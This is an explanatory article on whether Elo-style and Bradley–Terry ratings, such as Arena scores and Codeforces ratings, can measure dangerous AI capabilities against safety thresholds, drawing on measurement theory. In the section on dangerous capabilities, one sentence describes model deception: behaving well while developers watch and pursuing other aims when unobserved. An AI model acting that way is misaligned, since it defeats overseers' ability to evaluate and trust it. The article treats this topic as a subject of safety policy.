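# Elo-Style Ratings as Measures of Dangerous AI Capability

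## Ratings, scales and capability thresholds

An Elo rating estimates a competitor's strength from its record of wins, draws and losses. It is named after Arpad Elo, a physicist who became chairman of a US Chess Federation committee on ratings in 1959 and found that none of the systems then in use rested on a theory of measurement. The federation adopted his replacement in 1960, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. The method suits anything that competes in pairs. Researchers now apply it to AI models, where the opponent is either another model or a test task that the model passes or fails. "Elo-style rating" is a convenient name for all such scores.

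People working on AI safety have adopted Elo-style ratings to answer quantitative questions, such as whether progress is getting faster or how close the newest system is to being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Whether ratings can answer these questions depends on what kind of scale they form and what safety rules require of a measurement.

### What a rating gap predicts

The tables in Elo's *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) convert the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If Anna is rated 1800 and Ben 1600, the gap is 200 rating points, and Anna should score about 76 out of 100 in 100 games against him, which is odds of a little over 3 to 1. If Carla is rated 1400, the gap is 400, and Anna should score about 91 out of 100 against her, which is odds of 10 to 1. Doubling the gap squares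 the odds (3.16 times 3.16 is about 10).

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. Anna could score 76 points in 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws, and the rating gap would be the same.

Elo assumed that a player's performances vary around an average according to a normal distribution, and he set the standard deviation at 200 points. About two thirds of a player's performances therefore fall within 200 points of the average. On this scale, novices are rated below 1200, strong club players near 2000, and contenders for the world title above 2600.

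Game results can contradict these predictions. FIDE's official table (2023) gives an expected score of 0.92 for a 400-point gap, slightly more than the 10-to-1 rule implies, because the table follows the normal distribution and the rule follows a similar curve called the logistic. In the 836 games that ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* counts at a gap of exactly 400 points, the favourites scored 88.2%. With that many games, chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. An error of this size is tolerable in chess, but the curve that links rating gaps to results is an assumption, justified only as far as game results support it.

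An Elo rating has no absolute meaning. As Elo put it, "It is only differences on the scale that have real significance"; he kept the reference point of 2000 and the four-digit format because players were used to them. If FIDE added 1,000 points to every player's rating, the predicted results of their games would not change. Ratings are also not comparable between groups that never play each other, because each rating measures strength relative to one pool of opponents. A player rated 1600 in a school club that plays no outsiders may be much stronger or weaker than a player rated 1600 by FIDE.

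### Order, intervals and ratios

The usual terms for describing what a number can express come from S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist. He was responding to a British scientific committee that had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed classifying scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry. The fewer such changes a scale allows, the more information its numbers carry. The lowest of the four types uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. The other three types matter here.

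An ordinal scale conveys only order. In a race, for example, the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a hundredth of a second, with the third runner half a minute behind. Relabelling the places 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 5 and 90 would lose no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest. Equal steps along that scale have no physical meaning.

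On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 °C is the same rise in temperature as the step from 20 to 30 °C. Ratios are not meaningful, because the zero is a convention. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. Converting to Fahrenheit stretches the scale evenly and moves its zero. Both changes are permissible on an interval scale, but stretching one part more than another is not.

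A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. The Kelvin scale, for example, starts at absolute zero. The two objects are at about 303 and 333 kelvins, so the warmer one is about 10% hotter. The only way to change a ratio scale while preserving these ratios is to change the unit, as from inches to centimetres.

Different claims about AI require different kinds of scale. To say that model B is better than model A, we only need a scale that ranks them in the right order. To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale with meaningful intervals, because we are comparing one gain with another. To say that model B is twice as capable as model A, we need a scale with meaningful ratios.

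Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the three models score 10, 20 and 30 on some index. Whether these scores show steady progress depends on the type of scale. An ordinal index only ranks the models, so scores of 10, 20 and 50 would describe them equally well, as would 10, 20 and 21. Progress accelerates in the first version and nearly stops in the second, and the index gives no reason to prefer either. If the index is an interval scale, we can still double every score and add 30, which gives 50, 70 and 90. Progress remains steady, but the newest model's score goes from three times the oldest's to less than twice, so the original scores don't show that the newest model is three times as capable.

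People often break these rules, sometimes with good results. Stevens admitted that most psychological scales were ordinal and that psychologists averaged scores on them anyway, although averaging strictly requires equal intervals. He saw no point in outlawing the practice but advised caution about the conclusions, since the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

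Elo cited this classification and placed his own system among the interval scales. He also showed that the same results fit on a ratio scale if one records odds instead of points. A novice at 1000, an expert at 2000 and a world champion at 2700 then become 1,000, 316,200 and 17,780,000. On this scale, the predicted odds of the champion beating the novice are nearly 18,000 to 1, but the record of games gives no support for saying that the champion understands chess 18,000 times as well. A scale can therefore have sound intervals, or even sound ratios, for the odds of winning and have neither for another quantity that people care about more, which causes much of the trouble with rating AI models.

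### Dangerous capabilities and the lines drawn around them

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or can help a person do, that could lead to severe harm. Developers broadly agree on the main ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found three main capabilities of concern: helping someone make biological weapons, carrying out or strengthening cyberattacks, and automating AI research itself, which could speed up everything else. Some policies add deception, meaning that a model behaves well when its developers are watching and pursues other aims when they are not. Some also cover large-scale manipulation of people, or a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running.

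A model may be able to explain how to grow a pathogen and still refuse every request to do so. Safety policies treat this capability as the hazard and the refusal as one safeguard among several, since a user may get around the refusal or someone may steal the model.

A capability threshold is the point at which a developer has said in advance that its existing safeguards will no longer be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the definition used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: a "prespecified level of AI capability" that indicates a meaningful rise in risk and a need for stronger protection. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison had such thresholds as of December 2025. A developer whose model reaches one must typically guard the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) more closely and restrict what users can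 get out of it. Nine policies also set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Staff first identify plausible ways someone could use a model to cause severe harm, and the abilities that person would need from it. They then run a dangerous capability evaluation, in which they assemble tasks that stand in for those abilities and try to get the model to score highly on them. The company ties each threshold to a measurable score on the tasks. If the model falls short, the company can argue that serious misuse is implausible and that no special safeguards are necessary. Shah and colleagues also want forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold, so that the safeguards are ready by then.

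To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it is enough for the scores to put models in the right order, provided that someone has located the threshold on the scale. Forecasting when a model will cross it also depends on the distances between scores. For example, if the threshold is 1500 and the best model scored 1300 last year and 1400 this year, a straight line through the two scores reaches the threshold next year. Relabelling the three levels as 10, 20 and 50 keeps their order, but the straight line then takes three years to reach the threshold. Choosing between these dates requires a reason to prefer one set of numbers.

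Most thresholds are still described in words rather than scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic only 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively, and criticizes even the most precise of them for lacking a method of measurement. Rules are pushing companies towards numerical thresholds, however. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in a passage that METR reproduces, asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

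A good scale is not enough to make a number a good measure of capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a rule that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy. A count of operations is a ratio scale, with a true zero and exact multiples. But it measures the computation used to train a model, and two models with the same count can differ widely in what they can do.

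### What a rating would have to satisfy

Elo-style ratings look like a way to measure output instead, and they are now used in several places where safety is at stake. Forecasters extrapolate trends in scores from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public site where users vote between two models' answers. Developers include rating-like indices in system cards, the documents released with a new model that describe its abilities and risks. A US government evaluation reports its results in Elo points. Readers are likely to take these numbers as measures of general capability, and perhaps of danger.

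Four conditions would have to hold for that reading to be safe. First, a gain of 100 points must represent the same increase in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Otherwise, ratings may climb steadily while models' abilities jump or stall.

A single rating also works only if one dimension is enough to describe a model's capabilities. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer networks but a little worse at conversation, its overall rating can stay the same and fail to show the change that matters for safety.

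The rating scale must also be stable. A threshold of 1500 is useful only if a rating of 1500 indicates the same level of capability next year, after dozens of new models and tasks have entered the pool and old ones have left. Chess federations have to work to keep their ratings stable, even though human players' abilities change slowly.

Finally, there has to be a known link between the score and the ability to cause harm. This is hardly a problem in chess, where being good at the game is more or less the same as winning. But winning votes for helpful answers, or passing programming tests, is different from being able to help a novice make a pathogen. These abilities may well rise together, but evaluators have to show how closely, and at what score the help becomes dangerous.

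## How wins and losses become a rating

Suppose that users of a website have compared two AI models, A and B, 100 times, and preferred A's answer 75 times. To turn this record into ratings, we need an assumption about how the models' strengths produce the results. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a positive number for its strength, and a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together:

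P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A's strength *a* is 3 and B's strength *b* is 1, A wins three times in four, which matches the record. Strengths of 30 and 10 would match it equally well.

### One equation in three forms

The odds of A winning are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Under the Bradley–Terry model they come to *a*/*b*, here 3 to 1. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give as the second standard form of the model:

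log-odds that A beats B = ln *a* − ln *b*

Elo's formula is the third form. Take the logarithm of each strength to base 10 instead, multiply it by 400, add any constant, and call the result the rating *R*. The gap between two ratings is then 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*a*/*b*), so the odds *a*/*b* equal 10 raised to the power of the gap divided by 400. Putting those odds back into the first equation gives the formula for A's expected score:

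E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

The constants 10 and 400 only set the size of an Elo point. One unit of natural log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

| A's win rate | Odds | Log-odds | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
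| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |

Elo ratings have no absolute meaning because only the ratio of strengths affects the predictions. Multiplying every strength by 10 adds 400 points to every rating and changes no prediction, so whoever computes the ratings has to choose the zero. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) centres its scale on 1500. Arena uses an anchor, a model whose score it holds fixed. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that the anchor is Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, fixed at 1,114. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns against subtracting ratings that come from separate sets of competitors, because those ratings are not comparable.

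The equation also gives odds for matches that nobody has played. Suppose B beats a third model, C, with odds of 3 to 1, and A and C have never been compared. The strengths must then be in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, so A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this rule, that odds multiply along a chain, is enough to derive the Bradley–Terry model. The rule lets a site rate hundreds of models without testing every pair, but it is an assumption, and it fails if models beat each other in a circle.

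Some records have no solution. If A had won all 100 comparisons, raising *a* would always make the record more probable, so no strength would be high enough. Ratings are finite only if, however we divide the competitors into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A common remedy is to add a small penalty for extreme strengths, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* does. The undefeated model then gets a finite rating, but the size of its lead depends partly on the penalty, because the record can establish only that the model is stronger than the opponents it has faced.

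### From Thurstone to Elo

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a method for measuring by paired comparison in 1927, and applied it to social values as well as sensations. He assumed that the impression an item makes varies according to a normal distribution. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the equation above a year later, in a paper that later authors often date to 1929. He wanted to score chess tournaments in which some pairs of players had met more often than others. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on that paper, describes how Zermelo tested his method on the New York tournament of 1924.

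Few people followed up Zermelo's paper for about 25 years. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently found the same equation, which is now named after them. Elo built his system on the same idea, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, which he did not cite. His original version used Thurstone's normal curve, but *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) notes that people now practically always use the Elo method with the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

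### Updating match by match, or fitting everything at once

Elo needed a method that chess officials could apply to thousands of players whose strength was changing. His solution was to adjust both players' ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K, called the K-factor, is the most points a rating can change in one game. Chess organisations choose it by hand. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices as standard values. A high K lets a rating keep up with a fast-improving player, but it also makes the rating swing more from luck.

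In the earlier example, Anna is rated 1800 and Ben 1600, which gives Anna an expected score of 0.76. With a K of 16, a win earns her 16 × (1 − 0.76), or 3.8 points, and takes her to 1803.8. A loss costs her 16 × 0.76, or 12.2 points, and takes her to 1787.8. Ben's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If Anna wins 76 games in 100, her many small gains and few large losses cancel out, so the gap between their ratings tends to stay near 200 points, though it never settles there because every game changes it.

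Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. Suppose models A and B both start at 1500 and play each other 20 times. If A wins the first ten matches and B wins the last ten, a K of 32 leaves B about 130 points ahead, which predicts that B will win 68% of future matches between them. If we reverse the order, A is 130 points ahead. This is partly desirable for chess players, since recent form is evidence of current strength. But most AI models stay the same after release, so their recent results are no better evidence of their strength than their earlier ones.

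The alternative is to use all the results together and find the ratings that make them most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. Under these ratings, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, and the order of the matches has no effect. The two models with ten wins each get equal ratings. Elo's update is a rough, step-by-step version of the same calculation. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) describes it as stochastic gradient descent, which improves an estimate by taking a small step after each new piece of data. K sets the size of the step, and because K does not shrink, the estimate keeps fluctuating.

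Arena began with Elo's update in May 2023. According to the post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) by LMSYS, the research group that founded the site, the ratings varied so much that the group shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and combined the results. On 7 December 2023, LMSYS announced a switch to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Arena has used this method since, so the "Arena Elo" people still quote has not been calculated with Elo's update for three years.

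Arena has refined the calculation several times. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to votes from common types of battle, so that heavily tested models do not dominate the fit. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the equation for each bias to keep it from inflating the ratings, and warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind.

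### How far a rating moves when the model stays the same

Boubdir and colleagues measured how much Elo ratings depend on match order and K. They simulated sequences of 1,000 matches with known win rates, then reshuffled each sequence without changing any result. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the time, but when the models were closely matched, a single ordering often ranked the weaker one higher, especially at a high K.

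In one test, model A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time, so each gap should have been 191 points. With a K of 16, a single ordering of the matches put A 270 points above B, while the average over 100 orderings was 178. With a K of 1, the average gap was 118, probably because the steps were too small for the ratings to reach their correct values before the matches ended. Ratings based on human judgments of real models also depended on K and the ordering. Two versions of a model called Dolly, which split their matches 51 to 49, could swap places.

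Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging over at least 100 orderings. Fitting all results at once, as Arena now does, removes the effect of match order, but the problem remains wherever someone rates AI models with the match-by-match formula. With either remedy, 1,000 matches are too few to separate two models as close as 51 to 49, because luck alone can easily move the observed win rate by three percentage points.

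Ratings from programming contests are less stable. AI companies often quote a model's rating on Codeforces, a site where people compete to solve programming problems. The site uses Elo's curve, but each contest has hundreds of entrants. To rate a model, evaluators work out where it would have placed among the human entrants, then find the rating at which the formula predicts that place. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its model R1, and a later report gave 1,530 for the same version. On the Elo scale, a competitor rated 499 points above another is favored by nearly 18 to 1.

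Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, looked for causes of such discrepancies. They collected 37 contests from 2025 and wrote software to judge solutions to their 260 problems. They used eight of the contests, two from each of the site's four divisions, to compare the ratings of five models under different test conditions.

They first varied the order of submissions. An evaluator may have a model write several solutions to each problem, and Codeforces penalises wrong answers submitted before a correct one. Submitting the correct solution first instead of last raised one model's rating by as much as 394 points in a single contest. The average effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it was 17 points with the fewest solutions per problem and 70 points with the most.

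The choice of contest mattered more. DeepSeek v3.1's rating averaged 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, where the problems are easier and the entrants weaker. The calculation already allows for the strength of the other entrants, so the division should make little difference if Elo's equation describes these models well. Two contests per division are too few to determine how much of the gap is luck. But if part of it is systematic, adding more contests from one division will not remove it, and a company can raise its model's rating by choosing the division that favors it.

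Zheng and colleagues also ran the same models three times on the same eight contests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 on its first run and 1,483 on its third, a drop of 349 points, while Kimi K2 stayed within about 30 points. In one difficult contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points. The extreme figures come from very small samples, like a chess rating after a handful of games. Companies publish single Codeforces ratings without saying how many contests or runs they used, so readers cannot tell whether a rating is reliable or the result of luck.

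Arena's ratings draw on far more data, but the order of the leading models can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues wrote a program that estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recomputes the ratings to check the result. They found that removing two votes changed which model ranked first in a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes from the period when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking.

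Both votes recorded losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes matter because a rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected score, which is largest when a strong favourite loses. Removing the two votes moved this version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of the same model.

Huang and colleagues removed the votes that would most affect the ranking, so their result does not describe ordinary variation. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Their test also measures changes in rank, and removing two votes can reverse the order of two nearly equal models while barely changing their ratings. That would hardly affect a safety threshold based on points, but it would matter for any claim that a particular company has the strongest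 model. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, were harder to change. Replacing the top model there required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Well-chosen questions and judges may matter more than a large number of votes.

### What a confidence interval covers

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score to show sampling error, the error due to which votes happened to come in. If the site collected a new set of votes many times under identical conditions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the value that an unlimited number of votes would give.

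There are two common ways to compute the interval. The bootstrap draws votes at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It then refits the ratings, repeats the process many times, and measures how widely the ratings spread. Arena used this method until July 2025, when it adopted a formula that gives nearly the same answer with much less computation. The formula first finds the standard error, which measures the typical error due to luck, in log-odds. *CoArena* (2026) then gives the interval as the rating plus or minus 1.96 × 400/ln 10, or about 340, times the standard error.

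For two models that meet only each other, the standard error of the gap is 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of votes and *p* is the win rate. With 1,000 votes split about evenly, the interval is 22 points either way, and halving it takes four times as many votes. Lopsided contests are less informative. If one model wins 99% of 1,000 votes, the interval grows to 108 points either way, because only about ten votes went against the favourite and a few more or fewer would change the odds a lot. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. That many votes are enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but often too few to order the leaders.

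Since November 2025, Arena has also shown the best and worst rank each model could have, based on all the models' intervals. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. These ranges make near-ties visible, but a small number of votes can still change the ranking. When Huang and colleagues used ranks based on intervals, removing 29 of the 57,477 votes changed the set of models in first place.

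The way the calculation treats ties can make an interval too narrow. Zermelo suggested entering every win and every loss twice, and every draw as one win and one loss. Glickman points out that this doubles the apparent number of games. Software that treats the entries as independent results will report intervals about 30% too narrow.

A similar problem arises when one person casts many votes. A user who likes long answers will repeatedly favour the same models, so 100 votes from that user carry less information than one vote each from 100 people. *CoArena* therefore treats each judge's votes as a cluster when it computes intervals. *OSCAR* (2026) also clusters judgments of the same prompt, because they share its difficulty and may concern the same answers. Clustering widens the interval but does not move its centre. If judges prefer whichever answer comes first and the equation does not account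 for this, the interval will have a reasonable width but be centred on the wrong number.

When an AI judge is biased, adding more matches can make an interval less likely to contain the true value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes a test in which three AI judges scored 4,676 Arena matches, using five wordings of the instructions. Ordinary intervals based on a single judge contained the true value less often as the number of matches grew, probably because extra matches narrow the interval around a biased value without reducing the judge's bias. Intervals that allowed for differences between judges and wordings contained the true value at least 95% of the time, as intended.

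An interval also applies only to the conditions of the test. For a Codeforces rating, an interval based on Division 2 contests would not reflect the much lower score in Division 4. LMSYS had a similar problem in 2023, when it stopped pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Users had been wondering since June whether the update had changed GPT-4's performance, and some had found it worse in certain areas. LMSYS thought users might really prefer the older version. But Arena had retired that version in the summer, so it had faced different opponents, and the voters and their questions might also have changed. A narrower interval around each score would not have shown which explanation was right. LMSYS put the old version back on the site and began collecting new votes, including direct comparisons between the two.

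## Whether equal gaps in rating are equal amounts of ability

Suppose a company has collected so many votes that luck no longer matters, and its last three models are rated 1300, 1400 and 1500. The two gains are equal in Elo points, but this does not show that the models improved by the same amount each time. The win rates support part of that claim, and the rest depends on the curve the evaluator chose to convert win rates into points.

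Long before anyone rated AI models, psychologists were debating whether equal gaps on a scale represent equal amounts of what it measures, mostly for scales based on exams and judgments of taste. Their arguments also apply to AI ratings because the equations are the same.

### What win rates can establish

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divide measurement into two problems. The first is to show that numbers can represent the observations, and the second is to find out how much choice remains about which numbers to use.

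For paired comparisons, the test is whether A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Strengths that reproduce all the win rates exist if and only if every group of three competitors passes this test. Suppes and Zinnes use the name "Bradley–Terry–Luce systems" for records that pass. The name includes R. Duncan Luce because his 1959 theory of choice led to the same equation.

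Suppose strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit the record of three models, where the odds of one model beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Multiplying all three by the same number changes no prediction, but adding 1 to each gives 10, 4 and 2, which lowers the odds of the first model beating the second from 3 to 2.5. The strengths therefore form a ratio scale, and the gaps between ratings are fixed once someone has chosen the size of a point. In 1952, Bradley and Terry advised anyone comparing differences to use the logarithms of the strengths, according to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000).

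Suppes and Zinnes also proved that the strengths form a ratio scale only under the usual rule for turning them into odds, and that other rules work just as well. For example, we could square strengths of 9, 3 and 1 to get 81, 9 and 1, and set the odds equal to the square root of their ratio. Every prediction would be the same, but the top model would be 81 times as strong as the bottom one instead of nine times. Suppes and Zinnes see little reason to add a square root that has no psychological meaning, but they conclude that the choice among such rules "can be based objectively only on considerations of computational convenience".

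The choice between ratings and strengths matters more for AI. Ratings of 1400, 1600, 1800 and 2000 rise in equal steps, but the corresponding strengths are 1, 3.2, 10 and 32, each about three times the one before. People can describe this progress as either steady or exponential, and further matches between the models won't prove either description wrong.

The best argument for treating rating points as equal units of ability is that equal gaps mean equal win rates. This argument assumes only that the same curve converts gaps into win rates for every pair, and that larger gaps give higher win rates. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the two gaps are equal, whatever the shape of the curve. Suppes and Zinnes show that when the competitors are numerous and suitably spaced, such comparisons determine the whole scale except for its unit and zero.

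Evaluators can test the assumption. If it holds and A beats B as often as C beats D, then A must also beat C as often as B beats D, because when the rating gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D, the gap between A and C equals the gap between B and D. If a set of models passed many such tests, their ratings would form a sound interval scale for the tendency to win. Elo was right to claim that much for his system if chess players pass the same tests.

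### Two curves that agree on close matches

Evaluators usually build a scale by assuming a curve that converts every result into a rating gap, rather than by matching equal win rates. Statisticians call this curve the link function, and the two usual choices are the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model and the normal curve that Thurstone and Elo used.

Suppose that, of five models A to E, each beats the next 76% of the time. Under the logistic curve, 76% corresponds to odds of about 3.2 to 1, and these odds are multiplied over the four steps from A to E. Under the normal curve, 76% corresponds to a distance of 0.71 standard deviations, and these distances are added, which gives 2.83. The predicted rate at which A beats E is then the share of a standard normal distribution below 2.83.

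| Links apart | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A and B) | 76% (3.2 to 1) | 76% (3.2 to 1) |
| 2 (A and C) | 90.9% (10 to 1) | 92.1% (12 to 1) |
| 3 (A and D) | 96.9% (32 to 1) | 98.3% (58 to 1) |
| 4 (A and E) | 99.0% (about 100 to 1) | 99.8% (about 400 to 1) |

Both curves fit the close matches perfectly, but they give chances of A losing to E that differ by a factor of four. Finding out which curve is right would take many matches between A and E. In 1,000 matches, A should lose about ten times under the logistic curve and about twice under the normal curve. In 100, A would probably lose once or not at all under either. Testing the curves with matches between A and C would take more than 2,000 matches, because the predictions are only about one percentage point apart.

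The same disagreement affects the size of a lead. Suppose a new model beats an old one 99% of the time. That gap is four times as large as the gap behind a 76% win rate on the logistic curve, but only 3.3 times as large on the normal curve. Unless there are intermediate models to fill in the steps, the claim that the new model's lead equals four ordinary steps of progress depends on the choice of curve.

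Chess has enough games to test the curves. Gregory Lewis notes that chess raters moved to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted (Lewis (2026), *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*). FIDE's table still follows the normal curve. The favourites in ChessBase's sample of 400-point gaps did worse than either curve predicts, though errors in the players' ratings probably explain part of that. AI evaluators have less evidence about the curve's shape. Lopsided matches would reveal it, but a site that wants to rank the leading models has little reason to collect thousands of votes on matches whose winner is obvious.

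### Measuring two things at once

The argument changes a little when models are tested on tasks instead of against each other, since tasks never compete against tasks. It is also open to the old objection that ability may not come in amounts.

Equal gaps on a scale of weight are clearly equal amounts of weight, because two lumps of clay pressed together weigh as much as both did separately. Abilities can't be combined in this way, since two novices who consult each other do not play like a master. Many people once argued from this that psychological scales could only be ordinal. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a way around the problem, called conjoint measurement. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) explained it to a profession that had made little use of it.

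Conjoint measurement needs two factors that together produce a result, such as a model's ability and a task's easiness. It uses only the order of the results to test whether we can stretch or squeeze their scale, without changing that order, until each result is the sum of an ability and an easiness. If we can, and some technical conditions hold, both factors have interval scales with a common unit.

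Some data cannot pass however we stretch them. Here are invented success rates for three models on three tasks:

| | Task X (easy) | Task Y (medium) | Task Z (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Model B | 75% | 60% | 35% |
| Model C | 50% | 30% | 10% |

In the table, A beats B and B beats C on every task, and all three models find X easiest and Z hardest. A does better on Y than B does on X, so A's advantage over B must outweigh the extra difficulty of Y over X. Likewise, B does better on Z than C does on Y, so B's advantage over C must outweigh the extra difficulty of Z over Y. Together, these imply that A's advantage over C outweighs the extra difficulty of Z over X, so A should do at least as well on Z as C does on X. But A scores 40% on Z, while C scores 50% on X. Rescaling the percentages cannot remove the contradiction, because any rescaling that preserves their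 order keeps 40 below 50. This test is called double cancellation. A table that fails it can still be used to rank the models, but not to assign consistent sizes to the gaps between them.

The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, passes this test by construction. It is the simplest model in item response theory (IRT), a family of methods that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, which is Elo's equation with a question as the opponent. Perline and colleagues present the model as conjoint measurement for imperfect data, in which the true success rates fit the additive model exactly and the observed rates scatter around them. They add that conjoint theory does not specify which transformation to apply to the success rates, so one based on the normal curve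 would qualify as well as log-odds.

One test of whether the Rasch model's logistic curve affects the spacing of its estimates used records of 490 released prisoners. The items were nine yes-or-no facts that the US parole board considered, such as whether the person had finished school, and the "ability" was completing parole without a violation. One program fitted the Rasch model, and another searched for the rescaling that made the data most nearly additive, without assuming a logistic curve. The two programs' estimates correlated at 0.997 for ability and 0.985 for items, so assuming a logistic curve had little effect on the spacing.

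If the Rasch model holds, an item should be equally difficult whether we estimate its difficulty from high scorers or low scorers. Six of the nine items failed that test, so the scale lacked the model's central property. The overall fit statistic did not reveal this. It looked fine, if anything slightly too good, and eight of the nine items also passed individually.

### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks that even good fit statistics would prove little. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he argues that test designers have assumed abilities are quantities, an empirical hypothesis they have not tested. An attribute can have an order without having amounts. He partly blames Stevens, whose definition of measurement as assigning numerals according to rules allowed psychologists to call any scoring procedure measurement.

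Users of IRT usually state three assumptions: there is one underlying trait, nothing else systematically links a person's answers, and the curve has a certain shape. By using the curve, they also implicitly assume that the trait is a quantity. Michell says that when a model fits badly, researchers question the three stated assumptions but rarely question whether the trait is a quantity.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued in 2004 that checking a model's fit also tests its assumption that equal gaps are equal amounts of ability. Michell replies that test designers start with a large stock of questions and throw out those that fit poorly. With enough effort, they could find questions to fit almost any model, including one that assumes only that abilities can be ranked, so a good fit is evidence of careful selection.

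How far this applies to AI ratings depends on where the questions come from. Arena's users write their own, and nobody picks them to suit the Bradley–Terry curve, so a good fit there would be better evidence than a good fit on a curated exam. But it would be evidence about the tendency to win votes, while Michell's hypothesis is about the ability behind the wins, which matches alone may never test. Michell would withdraw his charge of pathology if researchers said openly that they were assuming ability is a quantity and that someone should eventually check. He does not ask them to stop using these models.

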